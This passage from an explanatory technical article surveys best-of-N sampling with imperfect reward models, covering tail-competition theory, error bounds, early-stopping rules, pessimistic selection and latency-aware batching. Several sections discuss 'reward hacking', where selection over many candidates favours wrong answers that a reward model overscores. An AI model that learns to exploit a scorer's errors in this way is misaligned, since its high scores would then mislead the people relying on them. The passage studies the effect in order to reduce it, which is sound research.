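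Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Both this experiment and the 2022 study used a larger model's score as "true quality", so neither measured human preferences.

### The best correct candidate against the best wrong one

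On questions with a definite answer, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scored correct candidate scores above the highest-scored wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this comparison to explain how best-of-N scales. As N grows, both top scores move into the upper tails of their distributions, so the result depends more on a few unusually high scores than on the averages.

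The effect of adding a second candidate depends on typical scores. Let p be the probability that a draw is correct and q the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. The second candidate changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. At very large N, accuracy depends on whether correct or wrong candidates have the heavier upper tail of scores. If scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the group with the larger standard deviation has the heavier tail, even if its mean is lower.

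This gives four patterns. The last column applies the conditions for normal distributions to the problems that Yano and colleagues tested.

| Pattern | Group with the higher mean | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy from N = 1 to 2 | Accuracy at very large N | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Correct | Correct | Rises | Approaches 100% | 18.1% |
| Delayed improvement | Wrong | Correct | Falls | Approaches 100% | 1.4% |
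| Reward hacking | Correct | Wrong | Rises | Approaches 0% | 70.8% |
| Steady decline | Wrong | Wrong | Falls | Approaches 0% | 9.7% |

The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. In the reward-hacking pattern, the wrong group starts behind but its maximum grows faster. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turning point

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / ( 2 · (difference in standard deviations)² ) )

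If the means differ by 1, the turning point n* is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, about 259 when they differ by 0.3 and about 268,000 when they differ by 0.2. Small changes in the scorer can therefore determine whether the turning point matters in practice.

The formula only roughly indicates the N at which accuracy peaks. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for wrong ones. The formula then gives an n* of 23, but calculating the accuracy directly shows that it peaks at around 8 candidates.

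| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 61 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 59 | 49 |

Performance peaks at 8 candidates but is only very slightly lower at 4 or 16. At 256 candidates, best-of-N is slightly worse than a single draw.

Even when the correct group has the heavier tail, accuracy improves slowly with an imperfect scorer. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect scorer and normally distributed scores, it shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of N.

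The test on real data used 2,878 problem-generator pairs from Brown and colleagues' data, with 10,000 responses for each pair. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the responses, and the team simulated best-of-N by drawing from each pool 1,000 times. A breakdown by reward model for three combinations of dataset and generator gave 18 cases. Correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong responses had the larger score variance in 16.

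The 70.8% in the table doesn't mean that accuracy fell on 70.8% of problems. With four of the reward models, average accuracy was still 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points higher at 8,192 candidates than at 32. For many problems, accuracy may not start to fall at any practical N. Variance can also mislead, because it counts very low scores as well as very high ones, and best-of-N never selects a response for a very low score. On the school mathematics problems, wrong responses had a longer tail on the low side with all six reward models.

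### What a scorer's average error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a more general result that doesn't assume normal distributions and also applies to responses of graded quality. Their "coverage" ratio, C, compares how often an ideal chooser would return each response with how often the model writes it. If the ideal chooser returns only correct responses, in the same proportions as the model writes them, C is 1/p, so a model that is right 10% of the time has C = 10.

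Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the generator's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the quality of best-of-N falls short of the ideal chooser's by at most

C/N + √( N · ε² )

The first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to appear as more candidates are drawn. The second grows because best-of-N can return a response up to N times as often as the model generates it. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on a few rare responses, selection can multiply their effect by up to N.

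With C = 10 and ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.45 for 25 candidates, 0.20 for 100 and 0.33 for 1,000. The best N grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3), which equals 100 here. Di and colleagues also proved that the shortfall itself grows with √N in some cases, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof.

No method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C · ε²), or about 0.03 in this example. Best-of-N can come close to that limit when answers are either right or wrong. In that case, the ideal chooser raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and the first term becomes e^(−N/C). With 46 candidates, the bound is about 0.08. But a developer would have to know C and ε to choose N this way, which is difficult because both vary from question to question.

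### Measuring a good N

A practical alternative is to measure accuracy at many values of N on questions with known answers. One pool of L scored candidates per question is enough. The calculation is like the one for Majority-of-the-Bests, except that no candidate can appear twice in a group. With ranks from k = 1 for the lowest score to k = L for the highest, candidate k wins a random group of N with probability

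(k − 1 choose N − 1) / (L choose N)

Adding this up over the correct candidates gives the accuracy of best-of-N on that question. For example, suppose a pool of five has correct candidates at ranks 3 and 4 and a wrong one at rank 5, the top. Accuracy is 40% for N = 1, 50% for N = 2, 40% for N = 3, 20% for N = 4 and 0% for N = 5. When N equals the pool size L, the top candidate always decides the result, so the developer should average over many questions and keep N well below L.

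Using the same N for every question is a compromise, since some questions would benefit from more candidates and others from fewer. Early-stopping rules are designed to set N separately for each question.

### Stopping when the scores look dangerous

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point while candidates are still arriving, without knowing which are correct.

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
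2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct group and the other as the wrong group.
3. If the lower group has the wider spread, compute n* from the fitted means and standard deviations.
4. Stop if the number of candidates has reached n*. Otherwise draw more and repeat the fit, up to a fixed limit.

The program then returns the highest-scoring candidate so far. The table shows accuracy in percent with a limit of 8,192 candidates, first on all problems and then on those that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking.

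| Reward model | All, no early stop | All, early stop | Hacking, no early stop | Hacking, early stop | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.31 | 37.29 | 3.66 | 7.92 | 27.6% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.51 | 37.56 | 17.85 | 19.99 | 21.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen3), 8 billion | 39.45 | 39.37 | 4.87 | 8.55 | 27.9% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion | 34.32 | 35.01 | 5.68 | 11.61 | 32.0% |

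Overall accuracy barely changes, so the rule's main benefit is that it uses a fifth to a third less computation. On the hacking problems, it recovers only part of the accuracy lost with large pools. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, stopping at 32 candidates would have given 15.71% accuracy on those problems, compared with 8.55% for the rule, but would have lowered overall accuracy to 33.45%.

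The rule can fail when wrong responses have a higher mean score than correct ones, which happened in 11.1% of cases. In most of these, the fitted groups swap places in a way that prevents an early stop, so the program behaves like ordinary best-of-N. Stopping early would do harm in the 1.4% of cases where accuracy recovers at large N.

### Distrusting unfamiliar responses

Reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text, so a pessimistic method gives less credit to a high score that may be an error.

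Huang and colleagues limit how far selection can move the output by not always returning the top candidate. Their program computes a cutoff λ from the scores, ignores any response below it, and draws one of the rest with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. It chooses λ so that the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β, a setting that controls how cautious the selection is. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with β = 0.1, λ is 0.5. The scores 0.8 and 0.6 exceed it by 0.3 and 0.1, so the program returns those candidates 75% and 25% of the time.

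With a suitable β, the pessimistic method reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Its practical gains depend on the reward model. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N using 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On school mathematics with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, but these results use the best β for each comparison, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

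In April 2026, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, proposed a penalty for each unfamiliar response instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses from the generator. The network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = reward score − λ · (prediction error)²

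Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one candidate has a score of 2.0 and a squared error of 1.5, and a second has a score of 1.4 and a squared error of 0.2, a λ of 0.8 gives adjusted scores of 0.80 and 1.24, so the second candidate is chosen.

Yu and colleagues tested this on up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with the same type of weak reward model. They trained the network only on responses to school mathematics problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

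| Score | School mathematics | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On school mathematics, the combined score beat the reward model by 9.6 points at 512 candidates and by 3.3 points when each used its best N. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model's scores made results worse there.

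Part of the improvement may come from answer format. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In an example from the paper, the reward model's top choice was wrong and also left out the marker, while the penalty favoured a correct response that included it. An accuracy of 1.7% would be easier to understand if the reward model gave higher scores to responses that the grading program couldn't read. Avoiding such responses is useful, but it's simpler than detecting bad reasoning.

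Accuracy depended on which features the network learned to predict. With 512 candidates on school mathematics, accuracy was 81.0% when the network predicted the reward model's features, but never exceeded 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse, apparently because it predicted the features of unusual text too well.

Neither kind of pessimism helps much with a common misconception, because text containing it is familiar and so gets little penalty. Either kind may also heavily penalize a correct but unusual solution.

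### When waiting has a cost

A server can generate 40 candidates at the same time, so drawing them one by one to save computation may make the user wait much longer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, November 2026) penalizes waiting time and allows at most two batches. The first batch shows how good the best candidate is and how busy the server is, and the program uses this to decide whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it.

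To put all questions on one scale, they replace each reward with u, the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower. If the best candidate so far has the value u, a second batch of n candidates raises it on average by

expected improvement = n/(n + 1) − u + u^(n + 1)/(n + 1)

With u = 0.90, ten more candidates add 0.038 on average, but with u = 0.98 they add only 0.002. The program draws the second batch if this improvement exceeds the penalty for drawing it. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per candidate plus 0.005 per second of waiting. At u = 0.90, a batch of ten that takes 5 seconds has a penalty of 0.035 and is worth drawing, while one that takes 8 seconds has a penalty of 0.050 and isn't. In practice, the program has to estimate u from the first batch, using a model trained on other prompts.

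Jacobson and colleagues simulated the two-batch rule on stored rewards for 24 combinations of a language model, a reward model and a set of prompts. Ignoring waiting time, the rule needed 10.1% fewer candidates than best-of-40 to reach the same average reward. Knowing u exactly would have saved 25.0%. Drawing candidates one at a time could save almost half, but would take about 20 rounds on average.

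The next table shows how much each rule reduces total cost when one second of waiting counts as much as 100 candidates. The first rule uses the server's average speed, and the second uses the measured time of the first batch.

| How a batch's time depends on its size | Average speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half fixed, half proportional to size | −0.1% | 2.6% |
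| Fully proportional to size | 9.9% | 28.2% |

The measured time is useful mainly when large batches take longer, as on a busy server. The simulation tested this under favourable conditions, because it assumed that the server's speed varied widely between requests but stayed the same from the first batch to the second. The method also uses the reward model's scores as the measure of quality, so it can reach a given score more efficiently but offers no protection if a higher score no longer means a better answer.
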